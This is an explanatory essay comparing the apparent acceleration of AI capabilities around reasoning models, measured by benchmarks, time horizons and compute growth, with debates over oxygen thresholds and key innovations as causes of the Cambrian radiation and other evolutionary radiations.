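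A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, one of which included every main release from the three largest American developers instead of only models that set a record. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

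Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The pair of lines fit those three best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several steepening curves also fit well, so the data are consistent with either a single change of pace or a continuing acceleration. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew which models came after the change.

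WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has targeted. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of tasks in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

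Epoch AI repeated the analysis for its capabilities index with data to 1 September 2026. The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the reasoning trend line was almost 5 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. By the following spring, faster growth had added more to the gap than the initial jump.

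Dating the change is harder. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 for the capabilities index, five months before the first reasoning models, and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon. Developers also made several changes within a few months, including using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer, so even a precise date would not identify the cause.

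Capability gains may have accelerated a second time in late 2025. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

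In a rough check using Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and about 24 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Some of the faster gain was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points behind the best model of its time.

Fable 5.2 also scored above the trend for the whole field, with 174 when the trend for that week predicted about 168 (90 percent interval 164 to 174). The trend rises 14 points a year, so the model arrived about five months early. The previous record, 169 for GPT-6 Astra, was close to the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, call Fable 5.2 "just one data point". A second model as far above the trend would make a new break much more plausible.

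The slowdown that some people expected has not yet appeared in the index. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 LessWrong post, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. That could still happen, as a year of the predicted period remains.

### How the measures distort the pace

METR's time horizon also has problems as evidence of acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem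 to speed up as models crossed this easier range, even if their underlying ability rose at a constant rate. Recent models' horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes, so this effect cannot explain why they keep growing quickly.

Human completion times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added many tasks that take a person more than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. By November, when METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

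That update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgment lags behind coding, but without older models' scores on the same tasks, they don't show whether progress in judgment has accelerated.

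Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress in real work. Benchmark extrapolations of the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time were 33 times longer than OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google observed. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and company work is messier than a benchmark in ways that might change as staff learn to delegate. Still, if he is right, the acceleration that Epoch AI found on benchmarks may be much weaker in real work.

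### Forecasters' surprise

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best model would score 32 percent by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most, as he points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

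Todd attributes his error partly to the trend he chose. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. Both were mistakes about a trend that already existed, so his surprise in 2026 need not mean that anything changed that year.

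Other forecasters did better, so whether a result counts as surprising depends on which forecast it is compared with. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same respondents were further off on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62 percent and models reached 82 percent.

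Converting the scores to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes a break easier to detect because it stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The survey gives a starting score of 2 percent, or 24 percent if OpenAI's o3 model is included. Starting from 2 percent, the rise to 40.7 percent is a gain of 3.5 in log odds, and the rise from there to 94 percent is a gain of 3.1 in less time, which suggests a moderate speed-up. Starting from 24 percent, the gain in 2025 was only 0.8, and 2026 looks like a dramatic break, though the size of Todd's error is the same with either starting score.

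Forecasters have also expected larger jumps than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. They did not, and he saw no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning. He had expected a leap and was mildly disappointed, although the trend had sped up. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

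Noisy measurements can also cause surprise. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would have meant almost no progress since January, while the high end would have exceeded her optimistic scenario of 40 hours for December.

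Yes-or-no milestones are especially poor evidence about pace. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though full validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was almost 30 years too late, but there were no partial scores from which to draw a trend.

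### Old models and old fossils

Missing evidence can mislead AI researchers much as it misleads paleontologists. An ability exists before anyone outside the company can test it, just as a lineage exists before its first known fossil. The delay is months rather than millions of years, but AI trends also span much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. If a skipped model would have fallen between two measured ones, its absence makes progress look more abrupt.

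AI researchers have a great advantage over paleontologists because they can often retest old models. Epoch AI's index includes versions of Meta's LLaMA from February 2023, which anyone with the files can still run on a new benchmark. A paleontologist cannot go back to the Ediacaran to check whether an animal had a gut. The Cambrian radiation also happened only once, whereas AI researchers can repeat training on a small scale, as Zhao and colleagues did with hundreds of random seeds.

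Some old models can't be retested, though, because companies have withdrawn them, and retesting the rest takes work. METR did not re-estimate its pre-2023 models when it changed its tasks in January 2026, so it could not compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. A retest can also give an old model better prompts and tools than anyone had when it was new. If the model then succeeds at a task it once failed, the ability is older than the record suggested, and part of the jump seen in later models came from researchers getting better at using them.

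## Oxygen, computing power and environmental thresholds

An abrupt change can have a gradual cause. An environmental threshold is a level of some condition, such as oxygen, below which a trait or way of life is not viable. If many animal lineages needed about the same amount of oxygen for some way of life, a slow rise in oxygen would have made it viable for all of them within a short time. Oxygen is the most popular candidate for such a threshold in the Cambrian. The obvious counterpart in AI is compute, which has also risen for years and which every developer needs.

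### Why active animals need more oxygen

An animal without gills or blood vessels gets its oxygen by diffusion through the skin, and its tissues use some of it on the way in. For a flat animal with water on both sides, the greatest thickness at which oxygen still reaches the middle is

L = √(8DC/R)

where C is the concentration of oxygen at the surface, D measures how easily oxygen diffuses through tissue, and R is the rate at which the tissue uses it. For typical modern tissue in well-aired seawater, L is about a millimetre. In water with 8 percent as much oxygen it falls to 28 percent of that, so a simple animal can survive a large drop in oxygen by being thinner. Hard-working muscle raises R and tightens the limit. Gills and blood vessels loosen it by carrying oxygen inwards.

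Hunting puts especially high demands on an animal's oxygen supply. *Oxygen, ecology, and the Cambrian radiation of animals* (Sperling, Frieder and colleagues, 2013) explains that a worm that eats mud works at a low and steady rate, while a carnivore needs oxygen in peaks because it has to subdue its prey in a burst of effort and then digest a large meal. Some swimming hunters recover by moving up to water with more oxygen, but a carnivorous worm on the seafloor cannot.

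Sperling and colleagues tested this on bristle worms, using 10 published surveys with 68 sampling stations in low-oxygen seas. Carnivorous worms were missing from 16 stations, all with less than about 15 micromoles of oxygen per litre, or roughly 5 percent of the level in the modern surface ocean. There were also far fewer carnivorous species where oxygen was scarcest. But half of the 26 stations below 9 micromoles had carnivores, so the limit is not sharp. Bristle worms tolerate low oxygen better than most animals and have had 500 million years to adapt to it, so the first hunters may have needed more oxygen than they do.

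The simplest animals need far less oxygen. In the experiments in *Oxygen requirements of the earliest animals* (2014), modern sponges survived at 0.5 to 4 percent of the present atmospheric level. Kumala, Thomsen and Canfield (2026), in *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals*, imaged the oxygen inside small pieces of sponge and found that the tissue lost oxygen whenever the sponge closed its outlet, so sponges routinely expose themselves to low oxygen. *The last common ancestor of animals lacked the HIF pathway* puts the earliest animals' oxygen needs even lower, because they seem to have lacked a genetic system that most living animals use to respond to oxygen shortage. But Knoll and Sperling (2014) point out that most familiar animals would die at the lowest level the sponges survived.

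Oxygen requirements differ greatly between ways of life. *A tectonically driven Ediacaran oxygenation event* collects estimates for thin Ediacaran animals such as *Dickinsonia*, and *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for people and for fire.

| Organism or activity | Oxygen needed, percent of present level | Source |
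|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of animals | 0.25, perhaps less | *The last common ancestor of animals lacked the HIF pathway* |
| Living sponges | 0.5 to 4 | *Oxygen requirements of the earliest animals* |
| Thin, sheet-like Ediacaran animals | 1 to 6 | *A tectonically driven Ediacaran oxygenation event* |
| Carnivorous worms at every station sampled | about 5 (dissolved oxygen) | Sperling and colleagues |
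| Permanent human settlements | 53 to 59 | Mills and colleagues |
| Open fire | 88 | Mills and colleagues |

### How much oxygen rose

Geologists use metals in rock to infer how much oxygen Cambrian seawater held. Where seawater lacks oxygen, uranium and molybdenum move from the water into the mud. If large parts of the ocean lack oxygen, these scarce metals are spread thinly, and any one bed of black shale contains little of them. Earlier researchers found a jump in both metals near the start of the Cambrian and took it as a sign that the whole ocean had become oxygenated. *Rise to modern levels of ocean oxygenation coincided with the Cambrian radiation* (2015) concluded from molybdenum that more than 97 percent of the seafloor was well oxygenated about 521 million years ago, at least intermittently.

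Stanford University reports that a much larger analysis, led by Richard Stockey and published in *Nature Geoscience* in 2024, found that much of the apparent jump came from organic carbon in the shale, which raises the amount of metal in a sample regardless of ocean conditions. After correcting for this, Stockey and his colleagues found only a small rise in oxygen in the air and shallow water around 540 million years ago. The deep ocean did not approach modern oxygen levels until about 140 million years later.

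The small rise in oxygen may still have been enough. Stockey and his colleagues estimate that shallow seas held between 0 and 22 micromoles of oxygen per kilogram for most of the roughly 460 million years before the Cambrian, and between 22 and 63 afterwards. Carnivorous worms disappear from modern seafloors where oxygen falls to a level within the lower range. But organic carbon in the shales also rose by about 70 percent, which suggests that food became more plentiful at about the same time. Either change could have helped large, active animals.

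Other evidence supports a small rise. *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition*, a study of Siberian rocks, concludes that low-oxygen oceans lasted well into the Cambrian. Short episodes of high oxygen remain possible, because Stockey's method is not designed to detect changes shorter than about 10 million years.

Estimates of past atmospheric oxygen differ by more than the estimated rise. Pruss and Gill, in *Life on the Edge*, put Cambrian oxygen below 10 percent of the present level. The tectonic model has oxygen rising by about half during the Ediacaran, to about a quarter of the present level, and other models have it reaching almost half the present level. A threshold of 15 percent, for example, would be higher than some of these estimates and lower than others.

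*Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* reports iodine measurements from three sites on the Siberian Platform, in rocks dating from about 527 to 519 million years ago. The platform was a shallow tropical sea that held more than a third of all known early Cambrian animals with skeletons. Iodine enters limestone only in a form that needs oxygen, so little iodine suggests little oxygen. The sites averaged 1.47, 1.02 and 0.65 micromoles of iodine per mole of calcium and magnesium, all well below the 2.6 typical of well-oxygenated water. Trilobites and reef-building sponges lived there despite the apparently low oxygen.

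Oxygen rose modestly in three pulses within this low background. During two of them, the number of fossil sites grew from 25 to 46, and around the third, trilobites appeared and diversified into 31 species. Between pulses, the reef sponges lost much of their range. This pattern is consistent with oxygen limiting where animals could live, but the third pulse coincided with a fall in sea level, which can also separate populations and create new species. The dating is too coarse to show whether the sponges diversified before, during or after it. Reefs also seem to have appeared earlier at the site with the least iodine than at the site with the most, probably because the water there was shallower.

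### Doubts about oxygen as the cause

If a rise in oxygen caused animals to evolve, it should not have come too long before them. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that animals need at least 0.1 to 1 percent of the present oxygen level. In some reconstructions, the atmosphere passed that level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, while in others it did so only shortly before animals originated. The lag also depends on which animals are considered, since a trilobite needs more oxygen than a sponge. A rise that came too late to explain the origin of animals could still explain the spread of large, active ones.

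Oxygen also rose several times, according to *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans*, including in a global event about 570 million years ago, some 30 million years before the Cambrian. *Dynamic deep marine oxygenation during the Early and Middle Paleozoic* reports that researchers have used a newly oxygenated deep ocean to explain nearly every important event in early animal evolution, from the general rise of animals to the Ordovician radiation, and have met persuasive counterarguments each time. Some oxygen rises will coincide with evolutionary events by chance because there are so many of both.

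Oxygen may not have risen steadily. Krause, Mills and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme variability in atmospheric oxygen levels in the late Precambrian*, challenge the usual view that it rose in a single step. *Localized and Transient Oxygenation of Shallow Oceans of Southwestern Laurentia* finds that shallow water there gained oxygen only in places and for short periods. Pruss and Gill argue that such instability both produced new species and killed existing ones. An early Cambrian extinction removed the Siberian kind of reef-building sponge, and reefs with frameworks of animal skeletons did not fully return for about 40 million years.

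Unstable oxygen levels could even have caused animals to diversify. Hammarlund, Bukkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Benthic diel oxygen variability and stress as potential drivers for animal diversification*, modelled a sunlit seafloor covered in algae, which make oxygen by day and use it at night. Daily oxygen swings were mild at 5°C, but at 25°C the seafloor went from fully oxygenated to having no oxygen in under 20 minutes. The researchers suggest that rising seas and a warm climate exposed many more animals to this stress while also giving them plenty of food, which favoured those that could sense oxygen and adjust. This explanation is based on models and has not yet been tested against fossils, but it gives a reason for animals to change once they had enough oxygen, which the simple threshold does not.

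The most radical objection comes from Nicholas Butterfield, a Cambridge paleobiologist who calls himself "a lone voice in the wilderness" and thinks that animals caused the rise in deep-sea oxygen, not the reverse. In Nautilus' *Complex Animals Led to More Oxygen, Says Maverick Theory* (2018), he argues that water with enough oxygen for complex single cells had enough for a fish. Such cells existed 1.6 billion years ago, but animals appeared much later because, in his account, evolution first had to find a genetic program that could build one. Many animals then fed near the surface and digested their food deeper down, which moved the low-oxygen zone to greater depths. Clearer water favoured hunters with good eyes, which dived deeper still.

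Butterfield (2010), in *Atmospheric oxygen and biological evolution in the aftermath of the GOE*, supports his argument with evidence from modern lakes, which can settle into a murky, layered state dominated by tiny bacteria or a clear, well-mixed state dominated by larger algae. Animals that filter the water can tip a lake from one state to the other. He thinks the ocean before animals was in the murky state, so signs of missing oxygen in deep water would be weak evidence of how much oxygen was in the air.

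Other researchers have found plausible mechanisms for parts of this. In a model described in *The Scientist*, early animals improved the supply of oxygen to deep water, which slowed the release of phosphorus from the mud. With less phosphorus, less grew at the surface and less decayed below, which left more oxygen. Lenton and Daines (2018), in *The effects of marine eukaryote evolution on phosphorus, carbon and oxygen cycling*, describe an earlier step, in which single-celled predators caused more dead matter to sink.

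Timothy Lyons and Charles Diamond, geologists at the University of California, Riverside, reply in Nautilus that later rises in oxygen had sources other than animals. Large fish diversified in the Devonian period, when forests were spreading on land and adding oxygen to the air, so it would be a strange coincidence if the fish had caused the rise. This is a good answer for the Devonian but a weaker one for the Cambrian, which had no forests. In the Cambrian, rising oxygen could have helped animals diversify while animals also raised oxygen levels.

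### Permitting a change and producing it

Even if the oxygen came first, it may only have permitted the radiation rather than caused it, a distinction that Mills and colleagues stress. Lifting an external limit can explain why a change happened when it did, but not how it happened. Knoll and Sperling write that oxygen may not have triggered the Cambrian explosion but might have contributed to it.

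Suppose a lineage cannot evolve some trait below an environmental threshold, but above it has a constant chance h of doing so every million years. Once the threshold is passed, the average wait for the trait is 1/h million years. If that wait is short, when the threshold is passed largely determines when the trait appears, but if it is hundreds of millions of years, the threshold was necessary and yet had almost no influence on the timing.

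This also shows why it helps to count lineages, the basis of the test Mills and colleagues propose. Suppose ten lineages all pass a threshold together. If each takes a million years on average to evolve the trait, all ten will probably have it within a few million years. If each takes 5 billion years on average, the first will take about 500 million years and the next about 560 million more. Lifting an outside limit should therefore let several prepared lineages change at nearly the same time, while a rare internal step should usually occur in one.

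The Cambrian passes this test. The Siberian study points out that skeletons, segments, limbs and heads arose independently in many groups within a short time, and suggests that outside triggers were at work. But the trigger need not have been oxygen. More food could also have set off changes in many lineages at once, as could new predators, which are an outside trigger for their prey. The lineages had also inherited many of the same genes, which could have prepared them all for similar changes.

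Failing the test is harder to interpret, because a trait that seems to have evolved once may have evolved several times. Small groups can die out without leaving a trace. An early success can also block later ones. Bacteria, for example, evolved two basic ways of getting energy from light, and Mills and colleagues cite modelling in which each keeps similar systems from evolving by taking the resources they would need. So the count of lineages in biology tends to be too low.

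More oxygen does not always favor larger size, either. Mills and colleagues describe experiments in which clusters of yeast cells became much larger with no oxygen and with 72 percent of the present level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 percent. Yeast is a poor model for the ancestors of animals, which could probably stir the water around them, but the result is a reason not to assume that a little more of an input always brings a lineage closer to a change.

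### How a slow rise gives a fast response

Suppose that lineages differ in how much of an input they need, and that their requirements follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If the input starts at x₀ and rises at a steady rate v, the share of lineages with enough of it at time t is

Φ((x₀ + vt − m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lineage at the 10 percent mark needs 1.28 standard deviations less than average, and the one at the 90 percent mark needs 1.28 more. The time between them is therefore

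T = 2.56 s/v

The response can be fast even if the rise is slow, provided the requirements are close together. Both s and v are measured here in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An s of 0.1 means that requirements typically differ from the average by about a quarter, and an s of 1 means that they typically differ by a factor of ten.

For the Cambrian, the midpoints of Stockey's two ranges imply that oxygen in shallow water rose about fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If that took 50 million years, s must be about 0.09 for the share of lineages past their oxygen threshold to grow from 10 to 90 percent in 20 million years. Seafloor hunters might have had oxygen needs that similar, but animals as a whole did not, since the needs of sponges and active hunters can differ tenfold. A slow rise in oxygen could thus have opened one way of life to many lineages at about the same time, but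 not every way of life at once. A short, steep pulse like those in Siberia would allow a larger s, because v would be higher while it lasted.

For AI, v is the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, and it later settled on about fivefold for language models. Growth has become less even since then. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted effort to reinforcement learning. Compute for that kind of training rose much faster for a while, increasing about tenfold between OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3, whose full releases were four months apart.

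| Growth in compute | T if s = 0.1 | T if s = 0.5 | T if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 0.4 years | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 times a year | 0.4 years | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 times every four months | 0.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |

The growth in the last row cannot continue for long, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training compute, it can grow no faster than the total.

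The spread, s, matters more than the exact growth rate, but there is little evidence about it. In the arithmetic example from Wei and colleagues, LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could add and subtract. That gap suggests an s of about 0.5, and so a passage of around two years, though two model families are far too few for a real estimate.

The same formula applies to tasks instead of developers. Fithian found tasks of 2 to 30 minutes almost equally hard for AI, so their s would be small.

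### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent case for the several-lineages test because many developers released their first within a few months.

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 |
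| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |

Seven developers made their releases in less than six months, which looks like the result of an outside limit being lifted. If that limit was compute, the formula requires the developers to have had very similar amounts of it. Their release dates have a standard deviation of about two months. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, that corresponds to an s of about 0.1, so most of the seven would have had to be within about a quarter of one another in compute.

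In fact they were far apart. DeepSeek's full reasoning model, R1, came out in January 2025. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is more than a hundred times higher. A hundredfold gap is about three years of growth in training compute, yet R1 came out before Grok 3. More efficient methods might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

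A better reading is that all seven had passed the threshold some time before, just as the oceans may have had enough oxygen for sponges long before any sponge existed. The closest equivalent to the sponge experiments is TinyZero, a January 2025 project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley. For about $30 of compute, they used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to search for solutions to number puzzles step by step. Pretraining that model took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. The newer model had much better training data, which may have included worked solutions written by other AI systems, so the experiment does not prove that this was possible in 2020, but it suggests that raw compute was not the main obstacle.

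Harder tasks have a higher threshold. DeepSeek reported that its method brought no meaningful gain on competition mathematics when it started from models with 7 or 16 billion parameters, and succeeded only with larger ones. The leading developers had trained models well above that size by 2023. Compute may therefore have made reasoning models possible without determining when they appeared, which would have depended more on when somebody found a way to train them.

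### Copying between developers

The several-lineages test assumes that lineages change independently. Animals nearly meet this assumption, because a trilobite cannot inherit a useful gene from a neighbouring worm. AI developers are less independent, because they read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's full reasoning but published charts in which accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Any competitor could see that the approach worked and was worth the money. DeepSeek then published its method and its model, which gave other developers much more to copy.

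This distorts the count in the opposite direction from biology. Among organisms, an early success can prevent later ones, so an easy change may look rare, whereas in AI an early success helps other developers succeed, so a hard change may look easy. Even if only one developer in the world could have come up with the original idea, seven might have had working versions six months later.

Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's preview came out ten weeks after OpenAI's, which is little time to start from nothing, and DeepSeek had already described the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use in a February 2024 paper on mathematics. Several developers were probably working towards the same thing. If internal records showed that three or four of them had working reasoning models before September 2024, without knowing of OpenAI's, the case for a shared outside cause would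 be much stronger than it is from release dates alone.

### Compute that progress pays for

Computing power grows largely because AI improves. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led investors and technology companies to spend far more on chips. Developers used the chips to build better models, which attracted more money. This is closer to Butterfield's account of the ocean, in which animals changed the conditions they lived in, than to his opponents' simpler account, in which oxygen rose for reasons unrelated to animals.

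A threshold in compute can still be real when progress funds the compute, but its timing is then no longer independent of progress. Suppose that s is 1 and compute grows fourfold a year until half the developers have crossed the threshold, when their success doubles v and growth becomes sixteenfold a year. The share of developers across the threshold takes 2.1 years to go from 10 to 50 percent, but only 1.1 years to go from 50 to 90 percent. This acceleration appears when the share is plotted against time, but not when it is plotted against compute. Anyone who sees an acceleration should therefore draw both graphs before inferring a new threshold.

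Lyons and Diamond dealt with the same problem by looking for a source of oxygen that animals did not control. For compute, the closest equivalent is the US export controls on advanced chips for China, imposed in October 2022. Chinese developers did not choose those limits, and their progress did not loosen them the way success increases a budget. If the controls held a developer to a tenth of its rivals' compute, and compute alone determined when an ability arrived, that developer should gain each new ability about a year and a half after its rivals. For reasoning models, DeepSeek's delay was ten weeks, and it was ahead of the other five developers in the table, three of them outside China.

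## Key innovations as the cause of radiations

Before reasoning models, developers probably lacked a method rather than computing power. Biologists often explain radiations similarly, by a new trait (a key innovation) rather than a change in the environment. Such explanations are easy to think of and hard to test, because every successful group has many distinctive traits, and most of them evolved only once.

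### What makes an innovation "key"

Some biologists define a key innovation by the way of life it opens. Wainwright, in *Key innovation and diversity in fish jaws*, describes it as a novelty that lets organisms interact with their environment in a new way and so expand into many new niches. Toe pads, for example, let anole lizards climb narrow twigs, leaves and blades of grass. A biologist could confirm this by watching lizards with and without pads, and would not need to count species.

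Other biologists define a key innovation as a trait that makes a group diversify faster. *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade* applies this definition whether or not the group's ecology changed. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of the group that includes bees, wasps and ants, defends the definition as a simple first step, because a strong correlation with faster diversification at least suggests that a trait mattered.

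The two definitions can give different answers for snake venom. *Toxin expression in snake venom evolves rapidly* (Barua and Mikheyev, 2020) compared venom genes in 52 species and found that the genes' activity had evolved in rapid pulses. Venom clearly helps snakes catch prey, but Barua and Mikheyev know of no clear way it would stop populations from interbreeding, so its effect on the number of snake species is still disputed.

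Defining key innovations by diversification also invites circular reasoning. Wainwright and Price, in *The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification*, note that biologists often call an innovation "key" when it has had a positive effect on later diversification. By that definition, the claim that key innovations cause diversification cannot be false. *Approaches to Macroevolution* gives flamingos and anteaters as examples of animals that differ strikingly from their ancestors but never became diverse. If there were 500 species of anteater, biologists would probably attribute that diversity to the tongue.

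One solution is to choose the innovations first and then look at what followed. Wainwright and Price did this with five feeding innovations in wrasses, a family of about 600 mostly reef-dwelling fishes. These include a split lower lip that helps cleaner wrasses pick parasites off other fish, and the throat jaw that parrotfishes use to grind up dead coral and algae. More than half of the tests substantially supported the innovation having no effect on how the feeding system later evolved. Only two innovations, both in parrotfishes, had substantial support for a change in the rate of evolution. The groups with the other three innovations contain few species, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. Still, all five innovations changed how the fish feed, and most led to little further variety.

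### Hox genes and eyes

The main candidate for a genetic cause of the Cambrian radiation is the developmental toolkit, a set of genes shared by animals that guides how their bodies develop. It includes the Hox genes, which control the body's layout. A mutation in one of them can give a fruit fly legs in place of antennae, so small genetic changes might have helped to produce new body plans.

The timing is a problem for this idea. Nearly all bilaterians have Hox genes, so their last common ancestor almost certainly had them too. Burrows suggest that this ancestor lived at least 546 million years ago, and molecular clocks suggest at least 573 million. Jellyfish and sea anemones also have some Hox genes, so the first ones must be older still. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists elaborate gene networks among the traits that should have brought immediate success but were followed by long delays.

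Hox genes also fail to explain why some groups diversified so much more than others. Velvet worms, soft-bodied relatives of arthropods, have the same set of Hox genes as arthropods. But they have only about 200 living species, which all look much alike, while arthropods have more than a million, from barnacles to butterflies. A defender of the Hox explanation could plausibly argue that the important change was in how Hox genes control other genes, and that it came later in some lineages than in others. But fossils do not preserve gene regulation, so biologists can only infer it from living descendants.

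In 2003 the zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that vision set off the radiation. He argued that the first animals with good eyes could hunt at a distance, and that their prey evolved armour and better ways of escaping. This explanation fits the timing better than Hox genes do, but not perfectly. Animals with mineral skeletons appeared in the late Ediacaran, well before trilobites, which date from about 521 million years ago and are among the oldest fossils with image-forming eyes. Parker's supporters can reply that the soft-bodied ancestors of trilobites had eyes that did not fossilize.

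The groups with image-forming eyes do not match the groups that radiated, either. Only a few phyla have such eyes. They contain most living animal species, but mainly because of insects, which diversified on land long after the Cambrian. Brachiopods, which are shelled filter-feeders, and the relatives of starfish both diversified in the Cambrian without image-forming eyes. The hypothesis can accommodate this, because predators with eyes also affect how prey without them evolve, but then comparing lineages with and without eyes no longer tests it.

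### Antifreeze in Antarctic fishes

The radiation of notothenioids looks much easier to attribute to a key innovation. These fishes make up about 77 percent of the fish species on the Antarctic continental shelf and more than 90 percent of the fish biomass. The water there is cold enough to freeze the blood of most fish, but notothenioids make antifreeze proteins that stop ice from growing inside them. The Antarctic group has more than 100 species, while the most closely related lineage outside Antarctica has one.

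*On the Origin and Trigger of the Notothenioid Adaptive Radiation* (Matschiner, Hanel and Salzburger, 2011) argues that antifreeze was the key innovation. It dates the start of the radiation to about 23.9 million years ago, which falls within a cold spell between 24.1 and 23.7 million years ago. But the uncertainty in that date runs from 31.9 to 16.7 million years ago, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

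A year later, *Ancient climate change, antifreeze, and the evolutionary diversification of Antarctic fishes* (Near, Dornburg and colleagues, 2012) found that most of the variety arose long after antifreeze did. *Genomics of cold adaptations in the Antarctic notothenioid fish radiation* (Bista, Wood and colleagues, 2023) used far more DNA and found more recent dates.

| Event | Near and colleagues (million years ago) | Bista and colleagues (million years ago) |
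|---|---|---|
| Antifreeze evolves | 42 to 22 | 26.3 to 10.7 |
| The living Antarctic group begins to split | 22.4 | 10.7 |
| Much of the present diversity arises | about 9 to 3 | many splits in the last 5 |

Under the newer dates, antifreeze could have evolved anywhere from just before the first split to 16 million years before it, so the long delay that Near and colleagues reported is uncertain. But in both studies, many species formed millions of years after the whole group had antifreeze.

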